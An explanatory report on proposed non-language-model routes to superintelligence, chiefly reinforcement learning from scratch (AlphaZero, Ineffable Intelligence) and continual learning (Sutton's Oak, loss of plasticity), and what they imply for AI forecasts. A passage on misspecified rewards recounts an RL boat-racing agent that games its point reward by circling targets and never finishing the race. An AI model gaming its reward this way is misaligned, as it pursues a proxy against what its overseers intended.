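# Routes to superintelligence other than language models, and what they do to AI forecasts

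## What counts as a route other than language models

Large language models (LLMs) are the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict human text and then tune it for use. The term now also covers versions that take in images, reason at length before answering and operate tools. Most forecasts of advanced AI extrapolate from these models' recent progress. Some researchers think a different kind of system could reach superintelligence first, and several have left large AI companies to build one. If they are right, forecasts based on LLM trends may be wrong about when superintelligence will arrive, how much computing power the first such system will need and how much warning people will get.

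It isn't obvious how different a system must be from a language model to count as a separate route, because LLM developers have already borrowed many of their rivals' methods.

### How developers make a language model

Training begins with pretraining. The network receives long sequences of text and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the whole process for six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. In pretraining, the largest model processed 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. It then trained with the same objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, while the developers extended the length of text it can handle at once from about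 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, so it may not answer a question put to it. Developers train it to do so largely with reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of RL. In RL from human feedback, training rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they don't. OpenAI's InstructGPT used this method to make a model follow instructions, and ChatGPT then brought it to the general public. In RL with verifiable rewards, the model works on tasks such as mathematics or coding, where a program can check the result. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model this way, in areas such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each version acted in a test environment,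 a verifier scored the outcome, and training reinforced what had succeeded. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model and trained it on worked demonstrations.

The last layer is ordinary software, often called scaffolding, that gives the model a memory, a web browser or a computer and lets it pursue a goal over many steps. The model's weights normally stay fixed during use.

The K2 Team writes that its model gets "most of its knowledge" from pretraining. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, gives the same account of frontier models and says that RL with verifiable rewards refines how they reason over what they learned from text. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1* and attributes the power of LLMs "almost entirely" to imitation learning, which means learning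 to produce what a human writer would produce.

That picture is becoming less clear. About 10 trillion of the K2 pretraining tokens were synthetic, so their link to human writing is indirect. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports that over the past year the later training stages have begun to match or exceed general pretraining in their use of computing power. For the K2 models, pretraining still used most of it. But the computing power a stage uses is an imperfect measure of the knowledge it contributes. RL on a hard mathematics problem works because the model can already read the problem and write a plausible attempt. A network with random weights would almost never earn a reward.

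### AGI, superintelligence and paradigm

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term in 2001, unaware that another writer had already used it, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Researchers have since defined AGI at different levels of ability. Genewein and colleagues require the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten domains of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. Expert surveys often use the term "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains as the ability to do most human professions at least as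 well as a typical person. Byrnes uses a more practical standard. His examples of what existing AI cannot do include writing a business plan, founding the company and growing it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. Because these definitions differ, two forecasters who expect the same progress in AI can give AGI dates many years apart.

Superintelligence is a system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, do not qualify because they are superhuman in only one domain. Genewein and colleagues require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to finish perhaps ten times sooner. Byrnes emphasizes learning. By this definition, a superintelligence figures things out much better and faster than people do in essentially every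 domain, but may know nothing about a given subject until it spends a day on it. A system that starts with little knowledge and learns very fast could fail exams that LLMs pass and still be more dangerous or more useful than they are a month later.

In this report, a paradigm is a family of AI systems that share a source of knowledge and a learning method. Genewein and colleagues instead separate "evolutions" of the current paradigm, on which a large community already works with frontier-scale models, from "shifts" such as wholly new architectures or optimisation procedures. They think shifts are nearly impossible to forecast. They count continual learning (updating a system's weights from experience throughout its use, without losing earlier skills) as an evolution. If systems are classified by their source of knowledge, an LLM that keeps updating its weights after release still belongs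 to the current paradigm, but an agent that learns everything it knows from its own experience does not.

### Three meanings of "non-LLM"

People who call a system "not a language model" may be referring to its architecture, its training objective or the source of its knowledge. Such systems often differ from language models in some of these respects but not all.

Changing a language model's architecture doesn't make it a different route. Nearly all leading LLMs are transformers, which compare every token with the others before it, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. State-space designs such as Mamba and S4 avoid that quadratic growth, and diffusion designs fill in several tokens at once instead of one by one. Neither changes what a text model learns from, so a Mamba model trained on web text is still an LLM. The K2 Team added a diffusion mode to its ordinary LLMs as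 an adapter, which speeds up text generation by as much as 2.2 times and which the team describes as lossless. Conversely, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent uses a transformer but isn't an LLM, because it learned from a very large set of computer-generated tasks in simulation.

The training objective is hardly a better test. LLMs learn to predict the next token, whereas a rival might maximise a reward or predict an abstract summary of what comes next. But LLM developers now also use reward-driven training on a large scale, and next-token prediction does not require language. Transformer's article describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT-style network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The network had the architecture and objective of an LLM, but its training data contained no prose.

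The third test, the source of knowledge, is the most useful. By this test, a non-LLM route is a way to advanced AI whose competence does not come mainly from imitating human text, whatever network it uses. The main reason to prefer this test is that LLM optimists and their critics disagree largely about how far imitating human text can take a system. Byrnes argues that imitation quickly brings a system up to existing human knowledge, after which it is unclear how to go on. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, improved slowly but then passed the best humans with little extra effort. Genewein and colleagues offer a similar thought experiment, in which a modern model gets as many training tokens as it does today, but they contain only the science from before Newton. They consider it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general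 relativity. They present this as an intuition and leave open whether such an "abstraction barrier" exists. The same study lists new mathematical results from LLMs, which make a strict barrier less plausible.

The distinction also matters for forecasting, because the trends that forecasters extend come from systems that improve as developers add data, computing power and tuning to one method. A system that learns from another source of knowledge follows its own trend, and it may not have produced enough results yet for anyone to estimate that trend.

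Under this definition, a non-LLM system may read books and learn about text, as long as it does not learn by imitating that text. Byrnes illustrates the difference with a person who hears a remark she does not understand and replies "huh?", whereas a pure imitator would learn to repeat the remark in similar company.

Some cases stay close to the line:

- *Robot control by trial and error.* *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes a small model that learned to operate a robot by writing code. In each round it attempted 16 tasks eight times each, and training favoured the attempts that did better than the other seven. It saw no demonstrations at all. But it started from Qwen3.5-4B, a pretrained model of text and images, so it counts as an LLM.
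- *Program search with an LLM inside.* In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve an LLM proposes programs and an automatic evaluator picks out the good ones. Start-ups that join an LLM to symbolic reasoning have a similar structure. These are LLM systems for as long as the search would stall without the pretrained model.
- *World models from video.* A world model predicts how a situation changes, including in response to actions. One that learns from video is a non-LLM system, even though people chose what to film and may steer it with written prompts.
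- *LLMs with ever more RL.* If the later training stages keep growing, a model could begin as an imitator of text and end with most of its competence earned by trial and error. "Mainly" is a matter of degree, and such a model could cross the line without anyone noticing the date.

A rough check for all of these is whether the system would still work without a pretrained text model. The robot controller would not, but AlphaZero would because it never used one.

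### The claim, and the claim it is easily confused with

The claim at issue is both that some non-LLM route can reach superintelligence and that it will do so before LLMs. The two parts need different evidence. Human brains reach general intelligence without pretraining on trillions of words, which supports the idea that another learning method can get at least that far. But this isn't evidence about when such a method will arrive, and a route that works may still reach superintelligence after LLMs do.

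Many critics of LLMs make a different claim, that LLMs will plateau before superintelligence, however much developers scale or tune them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar point when he said "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Let *L* be the date at which LLMs reach superintelligence and *R* the date at which the first non-LLM route does, with a date set to infinity if the event never happens. The plateau claim is then that *L* = ∞, while the claim that another route arrives first is that *R* < *L*.

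A plateau in LLMs does not imply that another route will overtake them, or the reverse. If neither LLMs nor any other route ever reaches superintelligence, LLMs plateau and nothing overtakes them. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, described a future like this, in which models get cheaper, spread into more products and matter a good deal, but bring no fundamental change. He compared it to the American space programme, whose share of federal spending rose about fortyfold in seven years and then halved, and which did not return astronauts to the lunar surface in the following five decades. He thought rapid progress to expert level and beyond was equally possible, and the eighteen months since have looked more like that. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed a slowdown or plateau before 2030 among the plausible outcomes.

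Another system could also reach superintelligence first without LLMs stalling, for example if it got there in 2035 and LLMs would have got there in 2040. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on RL and now runs a company devoted to it, seems to allow for this. When he set out on his own, he wrote of language, video and code models, "Other forms of AI will succeed in my absence." Byrnes, by contrast, thinks both that LLMs will stall and that another system will get there first.

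If LLMs plateau short of superintelligence and another route eventually gets there, that route will have arrived first, however long it takes. A plateau would mean that other routes no longer have to succeed before LLMs do, but it wouldn't show that any of them works. The definition doesn't depend on who invents the system. If LLMs design a successor that learns without imitating text, the successor counts as a non-LLM route, although its date would then depend on LLM progress.

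If language models don't plateau, a rival approach has a lot to beat. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on a benchmark of agentic work in October 2024, and that by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97%. Genewein and colleagues list a proof concerning a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Several of these rest on reports by the companies that built the models. The same study lists continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as remaining weaknesses. Byrnes concedes that a new paradigm will struggle to attract money or attention until it does something LLMs cannot.

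Five proposals have the best-developed case for reaching superintelligence without language models. Reinforcement learning from scratch, which Silver is pursuing, would extend AlphaZero's method from board games to the world at large. Oak, a design by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, is an agent that never stops learning from its own experience. LeCun's world models learn to predict the consequences of actions abstractly, leaving out irrelevant detail. Brain-like AI, the route Byrnes expects and fears, would run a learning algorithm similar to that of the human cortex. Small recursive networks and program search, the smallest in scale of the five, look for the rule behind a handful of examples, either by refining an answer over many passes or by searching for a short program that fits.

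## Reinforcement learning from scratch: from AlphaZero to Ineffable Intelligence

Reinforcement learning from scratch starts with a network of random weights and no human examples to copy. The system has to learn everything by acting and receiving rewards. The case that this could lead to superintelligence rests largely on AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The main objections to extending AlphaZero's method concern its reliance on things that a board game provides and other problems may not.

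### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that combines a neural network with a search procedure and improves by playing against itself.

The network takes in a board position and produces two outputs. One is a list of probabilities, **p**, with an entry for each possible move, which serves as a first guess about which moves to examine. The other is a number, *v*, which estimates how the game will end, from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). Neither output is informative while the network's weights are still random.

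Before choosing a move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible continuations. In training, each search consists of 800 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play, favouring moves that the search has rarely tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to good positions in earlier simulations. At the end of the line, the network estimates the value of the final position, and this estimate is included in the average for every move in the line. Good moves therefore collect more visits. The share of visits that each move receives gives a new list of probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than the network's original list, **p**, because the search has examined hundreds of later positions. A sacrifice that looks bad but wins the game five moves later can have a low **p** and a high **π**.

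The program then plays whole games against itself, choosing each move at random in proportion to **π**. Some added noise keeps it trying unlikely moves. When a game ends, the rules determine the result, *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1. Each position from the game, together with its search probabilities **π** and the final result *z*, can serve as a training example.

Training adjusts the weights, written *θ*, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

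*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.3 and the player went on to lose, the error is (−1 − 0.3)² = 1.69. The second term sums over all moves *a* and is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% but the search spent 400 of its 800 simulations on it, *π* is 50% and the move adds about 1.15 to the loss. It would add only 0.35 if the network had also given it 50%. Training therefore moves the network's probabilities towards those that the search took 800 simulations to produce. The last term, the sum of the squared weights times a small constant *c*, discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

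The updated network guides the next searches, which produce better games and better training targets, so AlphaZero keeps improving without a teacher. Self-play also gives the program an opponent that is always exactly as strong as it is. Even two random players will produce some decisive games, so the program gets rewards from the start, and its opponent gets stronger only as fast as it does.

AlphaZero's designers did give it some knowledge, including the complete rules of each game. Its search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. The designers also chose a network structure suited to a grid and scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves. But AlphaZero has no opening book and no hand-written piece values, both of which conventional chess programs relied on at the time.

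### Results in chess, shogi and Go

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, with the same algorithm and nearly the same settings. Each network then played a 100-game match with one minute per move. The opponents were Stockfish, the leading chess program; Elmo, the leading shogi program; and a version of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier self-taught Go program, that had trained for three days.

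| Game | Self-play games | Total training time | Overtook an established program | Result of the 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo, in under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

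AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than the programs it beat. In chess it searched about 80,000 a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. AlphaZero also rediscovered some human chess knowledge before going beyond it. During training it found for itself the twelve openings that people play most often, and it played each of them frequently at some stage.

AlphaZero's short training times required a lot of computing power. It used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network, so nine hours of chess training took about 45,000 chip-hours, or five years on one chip. It also played 44 million games, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. AlphaZero is a very strong learner but has poor sample efficiency, meaning that it learns little from a given amount of experience.

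The Go result is also limited because the match did not include a stronger version of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind eventually trained for about a hundred times as long as AlphaZero. DeepMind also chose the conditions for the chess match, and the fixed minute per move kept programs from saving time for difficult positions. These limits do not seriously weaken the main finding, which *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, describes as the first demonstration that a game program could be both general and strong. Only the learning method was general, though, since the network that mastered chess could not play Go.

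### The argument from experience

Silver and Richard Sutton turned this history into a general argument in a 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They wrote that in mathematics, coding and science, what systems can extract from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). They have two limits in mind. Developers have already used much of the best human writing, and even an endless supply would contain only what people have already found out, so it would not include a theorem that nobody has thought of.

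Silver and Sutton argue that experience has neither limit. An agent produces new data for as long as it runs, and the data improve as the agent does. AlphaZero's last games were more instructive than its first, because better players reach positions that beginners never see. Silver and Sutton therefore expect experience to "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems" (quoted in TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025).

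In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton expect agents that learn mainly from their own experience to differ from today's chatbots in four ways. An agent would have one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. It would act on its surroundings and observe them directly, as well as talking with people. It would plan and reason in whatever terms work best, which may not be human ones. And its rewards would come from the measured consequences of its actions. The change in rewards matters most to their argument. If a human expert scores an agent's plan before anyone has tried it, the agent learns to produce plans that look good to experts, and it earns nothing for a better plan that experts fail to appreciate.

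Most of the essay's argument is compatible with language models, because an LLM can gather experience like any other agent. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), which takes up Silver and Sutton's vision, starts from language agents and trains them on the situations their own actions produce. AlphaProof, the DeepMind mathematics system that the essay uses as an example, combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's algorithm. The essay therefore supports learning beyond human data, but starting without any human data needs a separate argument.

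### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has founded a company to pursue that further step. Fortune (2026) reported, citing British company records, that Ineffable Intelligence was formed in November 2025 and that Silver became a director on 16 January 2026. The London company wants to build what Silver calls a superlearner. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, describes this as an agent that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to major intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining and no imitation. Huang and Lin suggest that it could rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology and then go beyond them. Both are partners at Sequoia Capital, which co-led the company's first funding round, so this is an investor's description of a system that doesn't exist yet.

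The argument for avoiding human data is that starting from it may hold a system back later. Huang and Lin write that removing human pretraining raised AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to over 5,000. This overstates the effect, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and learning algorithm than the version rated at about 3,700. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero allows a fairer comparison. It rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master, which had the same kind of network and learning algorithm but was first trained on human games, at 4,858. Training without human games therefore probably explains only a few hundred points of the gain. That is still a large margin between two players, but it is far from enough to show that human data caps a system's ability.

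StarCraft II, a video game in which players build and command armies in real time, provides some evidence against learning from scratch. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the level of top human players in 2019, but it began by imitating recordings of human games. The game is so long and allows so many actions that a player choosing at random will hardly ever find a workable strategy.

Investors nonetheless put $1.1 billion into Ineffable in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (2026). It is less clear how soon the company expects to succeed. NeuronFeed's *Ineffable Intelligence review* (2026) says the company believes superintelligence is achievable within years, but NeuronFeed is a product-review site that earns commissions on sign-ups, so its review is weak evidence of what the company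 thinks. Huang and Lin call the timeline uncertain.

Much of the money will presumably go on computing. NVIDIA, which is working with Ineffable's engineers on a training system, says reinforcement learning needs different infrastructure from pretraining. In pretraining, a fixed body of data flows through the network. A reinforcement learner has to act, observe the result, score it and update its weights in a tight loop, which puts more strain on memory and on the connections between chips. The work began on NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell hardware, with the newer Vera Rubin chips to follow. On 16 June 2026 Ineffable also named Google Cloud as its infrastructure partner. The company had no product at that point (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

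In September, Ineffable Intelligence announced six senior hires, whom it calls cofounders, although none of them founded it (Constantin, 2026). Four came from DeepMind, and three of those, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Czarnecki will lead the science team and Oh will run reinforcement learning. The company does not appear to have published any technical results on the superlearner yet. The closest thing to a preview is work that Oh and Silver did at DeepMind. Kahn takes Oh's appointment as a sign that Ineffable will try to automate part of its own research.

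### A learning rule discovered by machine

Every reinforcement learning system needs an update rule, which determines how experience changes the weights. People wrote AlphaZero's loss function by hand. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh and colleagues used a machine to find the rule instead.

The researchers replaced the hand-written loss with a second neural network, the meta-network, which takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. The agents also make extra predictions with no predefined meaning, so that the process could find uses for them. The meta-network starts out random, so the agents' learning is random at first too. The researchers ran a large population of game-playing agents, each in its own environment and all learning by the same meta-network. They measured how well the agents did, calculated which changes to the meta-network would have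 made them do better, applied those changes, and repeated the process.

Oh and colleagues first discovered a rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari video games that are a common benchmark. It scored 13.86 on them, beating earlier hand-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 conventionally stands for a human player. Because the process developed the rule on those games, its performance on others is a better test. Disco57 also worked well on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games not used in its discovery. When the researchers added these to the original 57 games, the process produced a stronger rule, Disco103. They tested it on further unseen games, including NetHack, a complex dungeon game, and the puzzle game Sokoban. Across these benchmarks,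 the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods.

The rule improved as the process was given more environments and more varied ones. Progress over a longer period fits this pattern. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) trained an earlier learned rule only on toy problems. That rule carried over to Atari games, but its performance there was only non-trivial. Five years later, a rule of the same general kind outperformed the hand-designed ones.

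This is encouraging for a company like Ineffable because it suggests that computing power can partly replace human ingenuity in designing learning algorithms. If so, progress could speed up with little warning to outsiders. But every environment in the study was a simulated game or game-like task with a score. The process found a better way to learn from rewards that someone had already defined.

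### What a board game provides

AlphaZero had exact rules, easy practice and a clear reward, and most human activities offer none of these. Its search used the rules to compute the result of each move. A company deciding whether to launch a product has no such rules, since competitors and customers may react in ways that nobody has written down.

DeepMind has weakened this part of the objection with MuZero, a program to which Silver also contributed. MuZero learned its own model of how a game works and matched AlphaZero's strength without using the game's rules in its search. But it learned that model from an enormous number of games, so it depended even more on practice games being easy to run.

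Practice is harder to get almost everywhere else. If each of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games had been a physical experiment lasting one hour, a single laboratory would have needed about 5,000 years to run them one after another. Many important tasks take far longer than an hour, and some, such as running a country's economy, can't be tried again from the same starting point. Running many agents in parallel reduces the total time, but it doesn't shorten a single task that takes years. A learner much more efficient than AlphaZero could learn from less practice, but AlphaZero's results give no reason to expect one.

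Most tasks also don't come with a reward. *Echo* (2026), a study of agents that learn from their users, describes this problem in agents now used in open-ended settings such as an office's digital workspace. These agents gather a lot of experience but get no automatic signal of whether an action achieved what the user wanted. Self-play doesn't solve this, because it relies on a rule that determines who won.

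Defining a reward by hand can be worse than having none. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The agent never finished the race and instead circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

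The agent learned what it was trained to do, and the mistake was in the choice of reward. This mistake can't happen in chess, because winning is the whole aim and the rules define it exactly. Any simple measure of a goal such as better health or useful science is only a proxy, and a more capable agent will be better at finding cases where the measure and the goal differ. Misspecified rewards are therefore a safety problem as well as an obstacle to usefulness for a system intended to be superintelligent.

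### Learned rewards and rich simulators

In their essay, Silver and Sutton propose that the system learn its rewards. A person sets a broad goal, and a second learned component turns it into a reward by choosing and combining measurable signals. If the goal is to get fitter, the signals might be heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The person's later feedback adjusts the combination, so a small amount of human guidance could direct a very large amount of independent learning. Silver and Sutton also see a safety benefit, since people who noticed an agent pursuing something harmful could correct its reward before it went too far.

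This would probably have fixed the boat, because someone watching it go round in circles would have objected within minutes and the reward would have changed in response. The proposal is less convincing where people can't easily judge what they see, which is where a superhuman system would be most valuable. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal blog, also points out that Silver and Sutton don't explain how the process would work. They leave open which observations should become rewards and which signal should prevail when two conflict. Until someone answers such questions, the learned reward is only a plausible research direction.

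When real-world practice is expensive, an agent can practice in simulation instead. A simulator can run faster than real time, restart whenever an attempt fails, and run in thousands of copies. NVIDIA describes its work with Ineffable as part of a shift from human data to models that learn "through simulation and experience", and expects rich simulated environments to lead to breakthroughs in every field of knowledge. Huang and Lin write of an agent in "a world built to teach it". DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which also trained in simulation, provides some precedent.

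Sutton, however, doubts that simulators can be good enough. His own company is building agents that learn continually from the real world. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises his "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. He and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Silver and Sutton agree on learning from experience, but they seem to disagree about where the experience should come from.

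The disagreement matters because Ineffable's backers Huang and Lin hope for a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. In a simulated world, the machine would only recover the laws that programmers had written into the software. To discover anything new about nature, it would eventually have to run real experiments, with the time and expense they require. Language raises a similar problem. Agents in a simulation might well invent a language, but they couldn't derive English from first principles because it is a set of conventions. The machine would have to learn English from people or their writing. If the simulation included lifelike people for it to talk to, a language model would be the obvious candidate to play them, and that would bring back much of the human data that Ineffable wants to leave out.

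These difficulties are mostly absent in mathematics. A proof checker applies exact rules, uses little compute and gives a clear result, and a proof found inside a computer is just as valid outside it. The checker doesn't measure a theorem's importance, so a learner would still need some way to choose its problems. But mathematics is where AlphaZero's method has the best chance of working outside games, and LLMs are already very strong there. If a system started with only the axioms and a proof checker and proved theorems that the best LLMs could not, forecasters would have good reason to take reinforcement learning from scratch much more seriously.

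## Agents that never stop learning: Sutton's Oak

AlphaZero learned chess for nine hours and then stopped. Its weights stayed fixed during the match against Stockfish, so it learned nothing from those games. LLMs also learn first, and people use them afterwards. Richard Sutton thinks this separation is a basic mistake, and his proposed architecture, Oak, has no training phase. An Oak agent would start with almost no knowledge and learn the whole time it runs. The main obstacle is that standard methods of training neural networks work less and less well when training never ends.

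### Why a deployed language model doesn't learn

An LLM can use what a person tells it during a conversation, because the conversation so far is part of its input. If a user explains her company's accounting rules, the model can apply them a few minutes later. But reading the explanation doesn't change the model's weights, so it starts the next conversation without it. Some products save notes and insert them into later conversations, which adds to the model's input but still doesn't change its weights.

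Developers could in principle keep updating the weights from each day's use. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote, that this usually fails because new data affect a trained network too much or too little. They write that the usual way to add a lot of new data is to discard the network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. For an LLM, that can cost millions of dollars. Developers also extend the training of existing models, as the K2 Team did, but in planned stages with carefully chosen data.

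Two problems make continual learning difficult. The first is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning erases old learning. A network that learns Spanish and then trains only on Portuguese may lose its Spanish. The second is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn. After learning a thousand languages, it might learn the next one worse than a network with fresh random weights would. Researchers detect forgetting by retesting the network on old tasks, and loss of plasticity by measuring how well it learns new ones. A method that fixes one problem may not help with the other.

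### How networks lose the ability to learn

Dohare and colleagues set out to show that loss of plasticity is common and severe. They used 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, with 700 pictures in each class. Pairing the classes produced about half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained a network on one pair, tested it on pictures it had not seen, and then trained it on the next pair, keeping its weights. The tasks didn't get harder on average, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning.

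On early tasks the networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, those trained with standard methods did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, a simple kind with no hidden layers. Changing the architecture, settings or training algorithm affected when the decline began, but performance still fell severely across a wide range of these variations.

They also trained a larger network on CIFAR-100, another picture collection, starting with five classes and adding five at a time up to 100. At each stage, they trained a fresh network on the same classes for comparison. The continuing network did better at first because it could build on what it had learned, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh network's.

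The failure was worse in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", had to learn to walk forwards using PPO, an algorithm developers also use to tune LLMs. When the researchers changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode.

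The researchers looked inside the networks for a cause. A network contains many small computing units, which respond to different things at the start of training because their weights are random. As training went on, many units became dormant and the rest became more alike, while the weights tended to grow. The network therefore had less variety to build new skills from. Some popular techniques for improving training, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse.

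It isn't clear how far these results apply to LLMs. Dohare and colleagues write that a systematic study of LLMs would have cost too much. Another experiment used handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a new way for each task. Larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones, but even the largest, with 10,000 units in each layer, lost some over 150 tasks. The tests also switch abruptly between unrelated tasks, which rarely happens in everyday life. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) criticises existing test environments for continual learning partly because of such unnatural changes.

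### Continual backpropagation

The algorithm that adjusts a network's weights after each error relies on backpropagation, a way of calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps this procedure and adds a way to replace units that have become nearly useless. They had already presented it in a 2023 preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. After each ordinary update of the weights, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

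1. It adds one to the age of each unit.
2. It updates each unit's usefulness score, *u*, by the rule *u* ← 0.99*u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ|*w*|. Here *h* is the unit's current output, and the sum runs over the weights *w* that carry this output to the next layer. A unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or if the next layer gives it little weight.
3. It counts the units older than a set age and multiplies the count by a very small replacement rate. It adds the result to a running total.
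4. When the total passes one, it resets the least useful of those older units and subtracts one from the total.

A reset unit gets new random incoming weights, so it may respond to something that no other unit detects. Its outgoing weights start at zero, so at first it doesn't change the network's answers or damage existing skills. But zero weights also give it a usefulness score of zero, so without the age limit, the algorithm would reset it again before it had learned anything.

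Continual backpropagation replaces units slowly. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the last hidden layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001, so the algorithm reset about one unit in that layer every 200 updates. That was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in this experiment. With the same algorithm, the ant on the unchanging floor kept improving for all 50 million steps.

A much simpler method, L2 regularisation, also helped. It penalises large weights, as AlphaZero's loss does, and it kept ImageNet performance improving over at least 5,000 tasks. In the ant experiments, the researchers had to add a little L2 regularisation to continual backpropagation because the results otherwise depended too much on the exact settings. A later paper, *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), gives evidence that networks made only of linear layers don't lose plasticity, however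 many layers they have. Such networks can learn only simple relationships, so the goal is a network that is linear enough to keep learning but can still represent complicated ones.

None of these experiments showed a cure for forgetting. The ImageNet tests measured only the current task, and in the CIFAR-100 experiment the network kept training on its old classes to isolate plasticity. Sutton nonetheless says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to Sequoia Capital. Protecting the most useful units could plausibly help a network remember, but ordinary training still changes those units' weights, so the network might still lose old skills.

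### How Oak would work

Oak, short for Options and Knowledge, requires more than continual learning. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) list it as the eleventh of twelve steps in a research programme they expected to take five to ten years. Their agent is a reinforcement learner that acts and learns at every time step. They give human knowledge and prepared training data a low priority because they think methods that rely on them don't improve much as computing power grows.

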